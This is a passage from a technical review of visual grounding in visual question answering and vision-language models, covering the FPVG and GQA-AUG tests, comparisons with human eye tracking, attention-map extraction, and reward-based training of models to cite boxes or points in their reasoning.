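The paper compares each method with UpDn trained on the same infused input, so the extra gain isn't due to infusion alone. But the paper has no random-cue control, so some of the gain could still come from regularisation, as with HINT and SCR in 2020.

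Comparing spatial and semantic cues partly tests whether the accuracy of the cues matters, since spatial cues mark many wrong objects. Semantic cues were better by 2.4 points for VisFIS and 2.2 for attention alignment, so accuracy probably matters for these two methods. However, the cues also differ in form, because spatial cues vary with the overlap while semantic cues are all or nothing. For HINT and SCR, semantic cues were better by only 0.7 and 0.4 points. HINT and SCR gained less than two points in total over infusion, and it remains open whether random cues would have produced the same gains.

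### Right answers without grounding

Even good cues may fail to raise accuracy if models can answer the test questions correctly without grounding. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) used FPVG to count how many correct answers in four OOD tests were grounded. The table shows their results for UpDn as percentages of all questions.

| OOD test | Right and grounded | Right but ungrounded |
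|---|---|---|
| GQA-CP-large | 14.94% | 29.66% |
| GQA-OOD | 15.82% | 27.90% |
| VQA-CP v2 | 14.16% | 36.15% |
| VQA-HAT-CP | 11.83% | 33.94% |

GQA-CP-large is the re-split of GQA from the infusion experiments. UpDn's accuracy on it is 44.60% here, compared with 43.18% in those experiments, presumably because the two papers used different selections of questions. About two-thirds of UpDn's correct answers were ungrounded.

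In the last two rows, the columns add up to more than UpDn's accuracy, which was 41.53% on VQA-CP v2 and 40.80% on VQA-HAT-CP. According to the paper's appendix, this is because VQA accuracy gives only partial credit to an answer that one or two of the ten workers gave, while the FPVG categories count it as fully correct. The two rows can still be used to compare grounded with ungrounded answers, but not to break down the accuracy score.

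### A correct answer should require grounding and reasoning

Reich and Schultz compare these results with an ideal test, in which

correct answer → reasoning ∧ grounding.

A model can then answer correctly only if it relies on the relevant objects and reasons correctly from them. Reich and Schultz take their definition of reasoning from the computer scientist Corentin Kervadec, who defined it as answering without exploiting biases and accidental patterns in the training data. Kervadec suggested measuring reasoning by OOD accuracy, but Reich and Schultz object that his proposal leaves out grounding, since a model might reason correctly from the wrong part of the image.

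Both conditions are necessary, but they don't guarantee a correct answer. A model that meets both may, for example, give a synonym that the dataset doesn't accept.

In an ideal test, therefore, every correct answer is grounded, so accuracy equals the share of answers that are both right and grounded. Accuracy also can't exceed the FPVG score, because some grounded answers may be wrong. UpDn meets none of these conditions on GQA-CP-large, where 29.66% of its answers are right but ungrounded and its accuracy is 44.60%, compared with an FPVG score of 23.46%.

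The proposition defines what a test should require, so experiments can't confirm or refute it. It is useful because it separates grounding from accuracy, which researchers had often treated as the same thing. A model that reasons badly can improve its grounding without becoming more accurate, and if a test allows shortcuts, accuracy can rise without better grounding. This helps explain how HINT and SCR could gain as much accuracy from irrelevant regions as from regions taken from human annotations.

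The 29.66% figure probably overstates how often UpDn used a shortcut. It includes cases like the yellow bananas, where the model relied on the object but would have given the same answer without it. This effect may be large, because 57% of VLR's correct answers counted as ungrounded in the comparison of architectures, even though its rules are designed to find the answer in the relevant objects.

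The share of ungrounded answers also depends on the type of question. On GQA questions that ask for an open answer, such as a name or a colour, 54% of UpDn's correct OOD answers were ungrounded. For the remaining questions, most of which have only two possible answers, the figures imply about 76%. With only two answers to choose from, a model can easily give the same one twice by chance. Still, 54% is a lot, and the yellow-banana problem seems unlikely to account for all of it on a test where the usual answers are often wrong.

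### GQA-AUG, a test with altered objects

To build a test closer to the ideal, Reich and Schultz took about 16,000 GQA questions whose answer is the name of an object. They changed the answer and the model's visual input together but left the question as it was. For example, if the answer to "What is in the crate?" was "bananas", a program picked up to ten other names from the same category, such as "apples" or "pears". For each name, it rewrote the relevant feature vectors to match. This produced about 156,000 altered examples, with an average of 4.2 changed objects each.

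Because symbolic features contain the object's name, the program can replace "banana" with "apple" without changing the photograph. A model that uses the relevant objects should then answer "apples", while one that relies on the prior or on the surroundings will rarely give that answer.

| | Original questions | Altered questions | Altered: right but ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 40.09% | 16.27% | 3.70% |
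| UpDn, infusion | 41.67% | 64.36% | 2.94% |
| VLR | 39.08% | 81.23% | 3.97% |

Few correct answers on the altered questions were ungrounded, so the test comes much closer to requiring grounding than the four earlier tests. It also avoids the yellow-banana problem, because the new answer is seldom the one a model would guess without the object.

Infusion raised UpDn's accuracy from 16.27% to 64.36% without changing the answer frequencies in training. LXMERT, MMN and MAC scored between 14% and 21% without infusion and between 59% and 64% with it. Reich and Schultz conclude that the infused models had learned to use the relevant objects to answer. One sign of this is that UpDn's share of grounded but wrong answers fell from 14.70% to 4.90%.

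A model that scores 64% on altered questions doesn't necessarily understand photographs better. Infusion raised UpDn's score on the original questions by only 1.6 points. The altered objects always have the right name, while the detector often misnames objects in real photographs. VLR, which follows its rules whatever the detector produces, scored 39.08% on the original questions and 81.23% on the altered ones.

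This suggests a more charitable reading of UpDn's 16.27%. If the detector's names are often wrong in training, it makes sense for a model to weigh them against the usual answer. Doing so didn't hurt ordinary UpDn on the original questions, where it did slightly better than VLR. Infusion makes the relevant names reliable in training, so the model learns to rely on them, which helps very little unless the names are also right in the test, when it helps greatly.

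### Shuffled cues on GQA-AUG

In the doctoral thesis *The Role of Visual Grounding in Visual Question Answering Generalization*, Reich (2024) trained UpDn with infusion and VisFIS, once with the correct cues and once with the cues shuffled among the objects. The paper on infusion has no such control. The thesis uses a slightly different version of GQA-AUG, so the figures without cues differ a little from those above.

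| UpDn with infusion | Original questions | Altered questions | FPVG, altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 42.42% | 63.36% | 65.80% |
| VisFIS | 42.28% | 67.56% | 68.74% |
| VisFIS, shuffled cues | 42.62% | 51.94% | 54.30% |

On the altered questions, shuffled cues lowered accuracy and grounding by about 11 points each. Reich takes this to confirm that the test requires grounding. In the 2020 experiments on VQA-CP, by contrast, irrelevant cues made grounding worse but accuracy rose.

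Part of the contrast may come from the training method, because wrong cues do more harm in VisFIS than in HINT or SCR. Training HINT with shuffled cues on GQA-AUG would help separate the effect of the test from that of the method. With correct cues, VisFIS gained 4.2 points over infusion alone.

On the original questions, the three models scored within 0.4 points of each other. Shuffling the cues did not hurt performance there, even though it reduced the model's reliance on the relevant objects. The model with shuffled cues had an FPVG score of 36.74% on those questions, compared with 44.98% for the model with correct cues.

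## 2020 to 2026: eye tracking and the attention of vision-language models

FPVG requires a list of detected objects, which most current vision-language models don't take as input. Researchers have kept comparing models' attention with people's because this requires only an attention map from each. Since 2020 they have recorded people's eye movements during question answering, and since about 2025 they have included vision-language models in the comparison.

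### Gaze during question answering

In *AiR*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) collected the first eye-tracking dataset for VQA. Twenty people wore a headset with a built-in eye tracker and answered a total of 1,422 questions from GQA about 987 photographs. They read each question, looked at the photograph for three seconds and then answered. The relevant objects covered at most 4% of each photograph, so people had to search for them.

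Unlike the workers who made the VQA-HAT maps, the participants didn't know the answer in advance. About 22% of their answers were wrong, so the data include failed searches.

To measure how well a map A covers the relevant objects, the researchers standardised it,

A*(x) = (A(x) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the map, and averaged A* inside each object's box. A score of 0 means that the box gets average attention, and 2 means two standard deviations more. They scored each reasoning step separately. "Query" steps read off an attribute such as a colour, "relate" steps connect two objects, and "compare" steps compare an attribute across objects.

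| Step | People, right answers | People, wrong answers | UpDn with objects | UpDn with a grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4.17 | 2.03 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| Relate | 3.58 | 2.38 | 2.24 | 0.31 |
| Compare | 2.72 | 1.86 | 1.20 | −0.11 |

People who answered correctly had looked more at the relevant objects in all eight kinds of step. Easy questions may explain some of the gap, because everybody answered 479 questions correctly and these presumably count only toward the results for correct answers. UpDn did much better with detected objects than with a grid, but some of that improvement comes from the detector, whose boxes already lie on objects.

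On query steps, UpDn came closest to human attention but gave the correct answer an average score of only 0.29, its lowest for any step. People answered 63% of these questions correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model is worse at recognising what it attends to. Query questions also tend to have many possible answers, which makes them harder to guess.

Within query questions, better attention was correlated with better answers for UpDn with objects (0.33) and for people (0.28), but not for UpDn with a grid (−0.02). A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation, and UpDn's correlation was not significant for most other steps.

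People also tended to look at objects in the order of the reasoning steps. For "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?", the steps lead from the jeans to the girl to the bag. People explored the image generally for the first second, then looked mostly at objects from the early steps. In the third second, those who answered correctly moved on to objects from the later steps. Models with several rounds of attention went more or less directly to the objects from the last steps.

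An extended version of the work, *Attention in Reasoning* (2022), compared people's gaze on the same photograph under two different questions. The rank correlation was 0.709 overall, and it fell from 0.678 in the first second to 0.439 in the third. Much of where people look therefore depends on the photograph and not on the question, especially at first.

### VQA-MHUG

*VQA-MHUG* covers 3,990 questions from the VQA v2 validation set, chosen to be easy for people and hard for models. Three of the 49 participants viewed each question, with no time limit. A desk-mounted tracker recorded where they looked 2,000 times a second, on both the photograph and the words of the question.

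Two people's gaze maps for the same question had a rank correlation of 0.769. Gaze agreed less with deblurring maps, at 0.612. The gaze maps also favoured the centre of the image more, with a correlation of 0.473 with an artificial centre map, compared with 0.339 for VQA-HAT. (Das and colleagues had found a higher figure for VQA-HAT, using their own centre map and other questions.)

To check that the gaze maps covered the relevant areas, the researchers hid everything outside those maps in 300 photographs and showed the results to two more people. These two answered 62.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for people who saw the full photographs.

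A fixation may be part of an unsuccessful search, and people can also see an object in their peripheral vision without fixating on it. Gaze is therefore better evidence of how people search, and deblurring is probably better evidence of which regions they consider relevant, but neither shows what a person's answer depended on.

The researchers then compared the gaze maps with the attention of five models that had won or come second in the VQA Challenge.

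| Model | Accuracy on VQA v2 | Correlation with gaze on the image | Correlation with gaze on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid | 70.24% | 0.509 | −0.059 |
| MCAN, objects | 67.24% | 0.602 | −0.042 |
| Pythia | 66.00% | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| BAN | 65.91% | 0.582 | −0.132 |
| MFB | 65.06% | 0.530 | 0.225 |

Among the four models that use detected objects, attention matched people's more closely in the more accurate ones, as Das and colleagues had suggested in 2016. But the most accurate model overall had the lowest agreement, 0.509, barely above the 0.473 for the centre map.

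The researchers also tested whether similarity predicted accuracy on individual questions, since averages over a dataset can hide such a relationship. Greater similarity on the image predicted a correct answer for three of the five models, though the evidence for one of them, Pythia, is borderline. The relationship was strongest for MCAN with a grid, the model with the lowest average similarity. Greater similarity on the question's words predicted a correct answer for all five models.

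The researchers conclude that making models read questions more like people would improve their accuracy. A correlation doesn't show this, because easy questions could lead to both human-like attention and correct answers.

### Getting one map from a vision-language model

UpDn has a single set of attention weights for each question. A vision-language model has hundreds for every word it writes.

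LLaVA-1.5, for example, divides the photograph into 24 × 24 patches. An image encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a small connecting network converts the vectors into image tokens. The language model processes these together with the text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, several attention heads let every token collect information from itself and earlier tokens. The weight that token t gives to token i in one head is

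αₜᵢ = exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √d),

where qₜ and kᵢ are vectors of length d that the head computes from the two tokens. The sum includes text as well as image tokens, so the weights on the image usually add up to less than 1. Molmo 7B-D, an open model with 28 layers of 28 heads, produces 784 such maps for each word.

Information from the image can also reach the answer indirectly. In an early layer, the colour green might pass from the image into the representation of the word "bananas" in the question, and then from that word to the answer. The answer could therefore depend on the bananas even if its own attention to them is close to zero. In UpDn, by contrast, everything the answer uses from the image passes through one weighted sum.

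To get a single map, a researcher has to make several choices. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, proceed as follows:

1. **Token.** They take the weights from the position where the answer begins to each image token.
2. **Heads.** They average the weights over all the heads in a layer.
3. **Correction.** They divide the result by the same map for the instruction "Write a general description of the image." This reduces the influence of patches that attract attention whatever the question, such as those the model uses to store information about the whole picture.
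4. **Layer.** They either examine every layer separately or pick one using a small set of questions.

Some models need another step, because their connecting network mixes information from different patches before the language model receives it.

Whether a model seems to attend to the evidence in an image can depend on which layers are measured. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, measured how often a patch containing the annotated evidence gets more attention than a patch without it, where 50% is chance. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, the figure was 51.3% when they averaged attention over the first half of the layers and 67.6% for the second half. It was 79.1% with their own method, which selects the 10% of layers that best match annotated evidence on a small sample.

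If a study selects layers or heads by how well they match human data, a good match shows only that some part of the model has a human-like map. That part may have little influence on the answer.

Closed models such as GPT-4o don't expose their attention weights to outside researchers, so the attention results below all come from open models, none with more than 32 billion parameters. *The Illusion of Grounding* (November 2026) also reports attention for open models only.

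### Captioning models compared with gaze

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, recorded the gaze of 49 people on 200 photographs. The participants captioned the photographs rather than answering questions about them. In the "Describe" task, 22 people described the scene, and in the "Social" task, the other 27 chose a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to.

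The researchers trained four small captioning models on the same data. Each paired an image encoder, either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision Transformer (ViT), with a decoder that wrote the caption, either an LSTM (a recurrent network) or a Transformer. They averaged the attention weights over all the words in a caption. The LSTM decoders have one attention map, but the Transformer decoders have 32 heads, so the researchers chose the head that best matched human gaze on other photographs. They treated two large pretrained models, Molmo and Qwen3.5, the same way.

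The table gives rank correlations with individual people's gaze, as a percentage of the average correlation between two people's gaze. The "adjusted" columns remove the part of each correlation that a map of the image centre can explain.

| | Social | Social, adjusted | Describe | Describe, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| ViT and LSTM | 81% | 66% | 83% | 63% |
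| CNN and Transformer | 74% | 54% | 60% | 48% |
| ViT and Transformer | 57% | 52% | 47% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 54% | 66% | 32% |
| Outlines of all people | 98% | 92% | 80% | 72% |
| Centre map | 74% | | 94% | |

The LSTM decoders reached 81 to 89% of the human figure and the Transformer decoders 47 to 74%, even though having a choice of attention heads favored the Transformers. The decoders also differ in size and depth, so decoder type may not fully explain the gap.

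These percentages overstate how human-like the models are. On the Describe task, none of the four trained models beat the centre map. On the Social task, none beat a map that marks everyone in the photograph. Molmo is the most impressive of the six because it kept most of its score after the adjustment.

As with VQA-HAT, a model can match each person's attention map better than two people's maps match each other, so the agreement between people is not really the upper bound the paper calls it. On the Social task, that agreement averaged only 0.272. If each map is a common pattern plus independent noise, a perfect map of the common pattern would have a correlation of about √0.272 ≈ 0.52 with each person's map, or 192% on the table's scale. The best trained model would then score less than half the maximum.

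### Visual search without gaze training

*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, September 2026) tested whether the places a model selects change with its instructions in the same way that human gaze does. The study used 4,887 photographs with existing eye-tracking data and two models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B, neither of which was trained specifically on gaze data. Ten people had searched the photographs for a target such as a bottle, and another ten had viewed them freely in preparation for a memory test.

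For the main comparison, Zhang gave the models similar instructions and asked them to write the coordinates of places they would look at, instead of using their attention weights. For each photograph and instruction, Zhang collected 20 answers, kept up to five points from each and blurred the points into a map. The table shows Pearson correlations between Qwen's maps and the human maps. Gemma's results were similar.

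| Instruction to Qwen | Human search | Human free viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Search, target present | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Free viewing, target present | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Search, target absent | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Free viewing, target absent | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The model's points were closer to human gaze when the model and the people had matching instructions. The photographs were the same, so a general tendency to pick the centre or prominent objects can't explain this. When the target is present, pointing at it is nearly enough for a high score, and the prompt included that instruction. The photographs without the target are a stricter test, because the model has to pick out where a bottle would usually be. A network trained directly on this gaze data scored 0.68 with the target present, which was lower than Qwen's score, and 0.54 without it, which was higher than Qwen's.

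Zhang also built maps from attention weights, choosing layers by how well they matched human gaze on 54 other photographs. On photographs without the target, Qwen's search map had a correlation of only 0.21 with human gaze during search, lower than the 0.29 for its free-viewing map. The coordinates Qwen wrote were thus much closer to human gaze than these attention weights were.

Neither model reproduced the order of people's fixations during search. Qwen often gave the conclusion that the target was absent before listing places where it might have been. Zhang warns that similar behaviour does not imply a similar mechanism.

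### Attending to the right place and answering wrongly

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues used their maps to find out why models fail on small details. They tested BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL on TextVQA, where the answer is usually text in the photograph. For each layer, they divided the attention inside the box around the answer by the average for boxes of the same size elsewhere. The ratio was above 1 in most layers and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

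The models apparently found the text but couldn't read it. When the researchers added an enlarged crop of the correct area to the input, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the smallest text rose from 39.4% to 70.0%. Adding a crop of the area the model itself attended to raised its overall accuracy from 47.8% to 55.2%, without any training. The correct crop also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the smallest text, from 65.8% to 75.6%, but this doesn't show where GPT-4o had attended.

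Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models and called it "seeing but not believing". The deeper layers gave more attention to annotated evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers then darkened the areas that had received little attention and asked the question again. Across eight models from the LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 families, this raised the share of exactly correct answers by 5.7 points on average.

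Darkening adds no detail, so poor resolution can't fully explain these errors. The rest of the image seems to have interfered with the answer.

However, the result is weaker evidence than the slogan suggests. Because of memory problems, the researchers used attention from Qwen2.5-VL for LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 instead of those models' own. So the largest gain, 11.1 points for a LLaVA-NeXT model, doesn't show that this model had found the evidence itself. The four models from the other two families gained 5.5 points on average.

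A less accurate mask sometimes produced most of the gain. An older method, which masks the image using attention from the last layer, ranked the evidence patches slightly better than chance in the larger Gemma model (58%), yet it raised accuracy by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 for the new method. In the smaller Gemma model, the older method scored 51% on the same ranking and raised accuracy by 1.3 points, compared with 4.6. A comparison with random masks would show how much of the gain depends on finding the evidence.

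A sharp attention map is not a sign of a correct answer either. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL on 3,090 questions. They found almost no correlation between correctness and how spread out the attention was (−0.012) or how many separate areas it covered (0.001). Hiding the 30% of image patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. These patches probably matter, although hiding a random 30% would presumably lower accuracy too.

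*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) describes a model that attended only to a chair and answered "No" to "Is there a chair?" In 15% of the failures examined, attention was concentrated on the relevant objects. In 22% of the correct cases, attention was scattered, often because the question was about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

*Mind's Eye* (2026), a test of visual puzzles, also found that attention to the correct option correlated with higher accuracy, but accuracy stayed well below human level even where this attention was strongest. The paper concludes that such attention is necessary but not sufficient. The results support the claim that it is not sufficient well, but a correlation can't establish that it is necessary. Some answers were correct even though attention was scattered, which suggests that it is not necessary for at least some questions.

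### Human-like maps and reliance on the image

The LSTM captioning models had the most human-like attention of the four that Christian and colleagues trained, but their maps were almost uniform, equivalent to attending to about 195 of the 196 patches. People's gaze was about as concentrated as if they had looked at 18 to 26 patches.

The reported entropy suggests that a typical patch's weight differed from the average by only about 10%, though maps for single words may be sharper, since these are averages over the whole caption. Rank correlation ignores the size of such differences, and so does the standardised score in *AiR*. Making all the weights equal would presumably change the combined image vector little, but it would leave no ranking to compare with people's. A model can therefore get a high similarity score from differences in attention that hardly affect its output.

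Similarity to gaze is better evidence of what information a model has than of how it uses that information. If an attention map still matches human gaze after an adjustment for centre bias, as Molmo's does, the model has picked out things in the photograph that people also look at. If the match depends on the instructions, as in Zhang's study, the model has also taken the task into account. Neither result shows that the model uses those places to answer, and this distinction often matters because models can attend to the evidence and still answer wrongly.

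Researchers could test this with the masked photographs from *VQA-MHUG*. They could give a model only the areas people looked at, then only the remaining areas, and check when its answer changes, much as FPVG does with objects. They would also need to hide random areas of the same size, to separate the effect of losing those particular areas from the effect of losing any area that large.

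## 2021 to 2026: training vision-language models to use marked regions

HINT and SCR trained UpDn to depend on marked objects by adjusting one number for each object. Vision-language models have hundreds of attention maps and write their answers as text, so researchers have had to adapt grounding supervision. Some still train or adjust attention. Others train the model to state where the evidence is before it answers, by showing it annotated boxes or rewarding it for including a location.

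### Human-like attention inside a Transformer

Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Integration of Human-Like Attention in Visual Question Answering*, built predicted human attention into MCAN, a Transformer for VQA. Their system, MULAN, has no loss that compares the model's attention with people's. It multiplies human-like weights into the attention formula itself:

softmax(αᵢ · qᵢKᵀ / √d) V

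Here qᵢ is a vector computed from image cell or word i, K and V hold the vectors of the cells or words that i can attend to, and αᵢ is the predicted human attention to i.

As printed, the formula multiplies all of cell i's scores by the same number. If the cell has scores of 2 and 1 for two other cells, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 with α = 1, and 0.52 and 0.48 with α = 0.1. Cells that people look at therefore attend more selectively, but they don't directly receive more attention.

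The weights come from two other networks. One predicts where people look during three seconds of viewing an image. It doesn't receive the question, so every question about a photograph gets the same map. The other predicts attention to each word of the question. It keeps training with the VQA model, so its predictions may drift from human attention.

| Human-like attention on | Accuracy on VQA v2 |
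|---|---|
| Neither | 73.65% |
| Image only | 73.67% |
| Question only | 73.77% |
| Both | 73.98% |

The image maps alone added 0.02 points, so there is almost no sign that human visual attention helped by itself. Using both added 0.33 points, but this was the best of seven ways of placing the weights in the network that Sood and colleagues compared on this same test set. Four of the other six scored below the model with no human attention. On the validation set, using both added a statistically significant 0.22 points.

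The model without human attention had the same training settings but lacked the extra network for the question, so some of the gain could come from that network's added parameters. The researchers didn't try random or shuffled maps, or remove regions to see whether the answers changed. The test data also came from the same distribution as the training data, so relying on the language prior raises scores.

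### Writing a box before the answer

Many vision-language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Shao, Zong and colleagues (2024), in *Visual CoT*, added an image location to this text. They assembled 438,000 questions from 12 datasets, each with a box around the region needed to answer it. About 98,000 also have reasoning steps written by GPT-4.

For documents and other images with text, the boxes come from a text-recognition program that found the words matching the answer. For photographs, they mostly come from existing object annotations. Most of the boxes are therefore not new human judgements of relevance. The average box covers about 13% of the image.

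The trained model, VisCoT, works in three steps:

1. **Box.** The model receives the image and question, along with a request for the region that would help it answer, and writes the coordinates of a box.
2. **Crop.** A program cuts out the area around the box, and the image encoder processes it separately.
3. **Answer.** The model answers from the whole image and the crop together.

During training, the crop always comes from the annotated box. Unlike a heat map, the box changes the model's input. Small print that is unreadable when a whole page shrinks to 224 × 224 pixels may be legible in the crop.

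Shao and colleagues tested how much the box matters by giving the trained model different crops. ChatGPT graded the answers from 0 to 1. DocVQA consists of scanned documents, and the questions in the last column are about the features of birds.

| Crop | All 12 datasets | DocVQA | GQA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.170 | 0.600 | 0.534 |
| Random box | 0.453 | 0.208 | 0.477 | 0.683 |
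| Centre of the image | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.547 | 0.609 |
| Model's own box | 0.550 | 0.355 | 0.616 | 0.556 |
| Annotated box | 0.752 | 0.774 | 0.796 | 0.577 |

On average, a random crop barely raised the score, while the model's own crop raised it by about 0.11. This is good evidence that the answers depend on what the crop shows. On GQA, a random crop lowered the score by 0.12, so the wrong region can mislead the model. On the bird questions, however, random crops scored higher than even the annotated ones.

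The paper treats the result with annotated boxes as the model's upper bound. But for documents, the program found those boxes by searching for the answer, so they reveal where the answer is. This probably explains part of the increase from 0.355 to 0.774 on DocVQA.

This experiment uses random boxes only at test time. Its results show that the trained model uses its crop, but not whether training on correct boxes was necessary. Testing that would require training one model on random boxes and another on the same questions without boxes, and the paper's main experiments include neither. The "None" row can't substitute for the model trained without boxes, because a model trained with crops may do unusually badly without one.

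Later datasets have extended the idea. For example, CoCoT-70K, introduced in *Watch Wider and Think Deeper* (2026), includes questions with several boxes.

### Rewarding any box at all

Reinforcement learning makes annotated boxes unnecessary. The model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the systems below use a method called GRPO, which compares each response with the others to the same question. If response i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

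Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest.

Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, used this method to train models to include boxes in their reasoning, with only 20 questions. The model doesn't receive a crop after writing a box, so the coordinates can only help it use the image it already has. A response can earn:

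- 1 point for dividing its reasoning into two correctly marked parts
- 0.5 points for containing at least one box, meaning four whole numbers separated by commas
- 0.5 points, on counting questions, if the number of boxes equals the correct count
- up to 1.1 points for the answer, mostly from GPT-4o's judgement of whether it is correct

The reward does not depend on where the box is, so a box around an empty patch of sky gets the same half point as one around the relevant object.

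The trained models still learned to place boxes fairly well. On TallyQA, a counting dataset, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model's boxes had an average overlap of 0.447 with the annotated regions, compared with 0.284 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same 20 examples. Accuracy rose from 40.8% to 47.8% on TallyQA and from 49.5% to 72.9% on questions about spatial relations. On GQA, it rose from 55.4% to 62.8%, but ordinary fine-tuning reached 64.6%.

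The main experiments don't include a model trained with the same reinforcement learning but without boxes, so they can't show that the boxes caused these gains. Rewarding correct answers might have produced much of the improvement by itself.

Fan and colleagues tested whether the boxes affect what the model does next. For 100 GQA questions, they deleted the boxes from the first part of the reasoning and had the model write the second part again. The model's attention to the image then decreased. They don't report how often the final answer changed, and deleting coordinates from the text leaves the object in the image, so the test can't show whether the answer depends on the object.

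One of the paper's examples shows how loosely the boxes and the text can be connected. When asked how many zebras are in a photograph, the model answers six but lists seven boxes, and seven is the correct number. Its output then confirms that the boxes are accurate but does not mention that they contradict the count.

### Points in every reasoning step

In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025) trained a model called ViGoRL to attach a point, a pair of image coordinates, to each step of its reasoning. They first had a much larger model explore many lines of reasoning for 1,500 questions, which produced about 30,000 examples with points. ViGoRL learned to imitate these and then trained with GRPO. On spatial questions, it was rewarded for correct answers and validly formatted coordinates. As in GRIT, the reward didn't depend on whether the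 points were in the right place.

The researchers ran the comparison that GRIT lacks, repeating the whole procedure without coordinates in the examples. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two tests of mainly spatial reasoning. Only SAT-2 resembles the training questions.

| | SAT-2 | BLINK |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| GRPO alone | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Examples without points, then GRPO | 58.7% | 45.4% |
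| Examples with points, then GRPO (ViGoRL) | 62.9% | 48.5% |

ViGoRL beat GRPO alone by 12.9 points on SAT-2, but about two-thirds of this lead remained without any coordinates. The larger model's reasoning examples therefore seem to have mattered more than the coordinates. The 4.2 points lost without coordinates are well outside the margin of error. On BLINK, the corresponding loss of 3.1 points is about as large as its margin of error, if the two scores are treated as independent.

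The model with points also mentioned more regions, 3.5 per question compared with 1.7 without points. Sarch and colleagues see this as a sign that pointing makes the model explore the image. But GPT-4o counted the regions from the written reasoning, so the figures don't show whether the model's answers depended on those regions.

In a small study, people judged that 72.8% of the points referred to the right place. They rated the points' helpfulness at 3.81 out of 5 when correct and 2.26 when wrong. These ratings measure how plausible the reasoning is. According to the paper, the model also sometimes earns the full reward for a correct answer even though its reasoning is partly wrong.

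A second version of ViGoRL can request an enlarged crop around a point. Without an extra reward for choosing different places, it soon stopped requesting further crops. On V*Bench, a test of finding small details in large photographs, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 79.1% without crops and 81.2% with them, a difference within the margin of error.

### A correct box and an answer from the prior

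A model can learn to mark the right object and still ignore it when answering. Suppose 90% of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow, and two models train with GRIT's reward on the question "What color are the bananas?" Both always draw a correct box around the bananas, but one reads the colour from the image and the other writes "yellow" because that is the usual answer.

| | Reads the colour | Answers from the question |
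|---|---|---|
| Box | around the bananas | around the bananas |
| Reward for yellow bananas | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Reward for green bananas | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Average reward | 2.60 | 2.49 |

The average rewards are almost the same. Somebody who checked only the boxes would find no difference at all.

GRPO can correct the second model, but only on photographs of green bananas. When the bananas are yellow, all of the model's responses earn 2.6, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about colour. If the bananas are green and one of four responses is "green" while the others are "yellow", the rewards are 2.6, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. "Green" then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each "yellow" gets −0.58, which strongly reinforces the correct answer. But if the prior is so strong that all four responses are "yellow", the advantages are zero again.

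Researchers could tell the models apart by recolouring only the bananas. Covering yellow bananas would be less informative, for the same reason that FPVG can misclassify such answers.

### Self-Saliency: rewarding attention to what the text describes

Several recent methods reward or steer a vision-language model's attention towards a region chosen from the image and the question. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, argue that this rules out other lines of reasoning that might also lead to the correct answer. Their method, Self-Saliency, takes the region from the model's own reasoning. It starts with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, already fine-tuned on examples of written reasoning, and scores each new response as follows:

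1. **Observations.** A program splits the response into sentences. A classifier keeps those that describe the image, such as "there is a red car on the left", and discards plans, deductions and filler.
2. **Regions.** A separate detector, Grounding-DINO, draws boxes around the objects that each observation mentions. The target region u is everything inside these boxes.
3. **Attention.** For each image patch p, the program averages the attention weights from all the tokens in the sentence. It calls the result sal(p). Only two attention heads count, both in layer 22 of 36. The researchers chose them because, before training, the reward computed from these heads correlated most strongly with correct answers.
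4. **Score.** The score for sentence s is the average attention inside the region, divided by the highest attention anywhere in the image:

φ(s) = [(1/|u|) Σ sal(p), over p in u] / max sal(p), over the whole image.

The attention reward is the average of φ over all the observations. It is multiplied by 0.4 and added to three other rewards: one for an exactly matching answer, one for GPT-4o mini's judgement of the answer, and one for correct formatting. GRPO then compares eight responses to each question. The detector is needed only during training.

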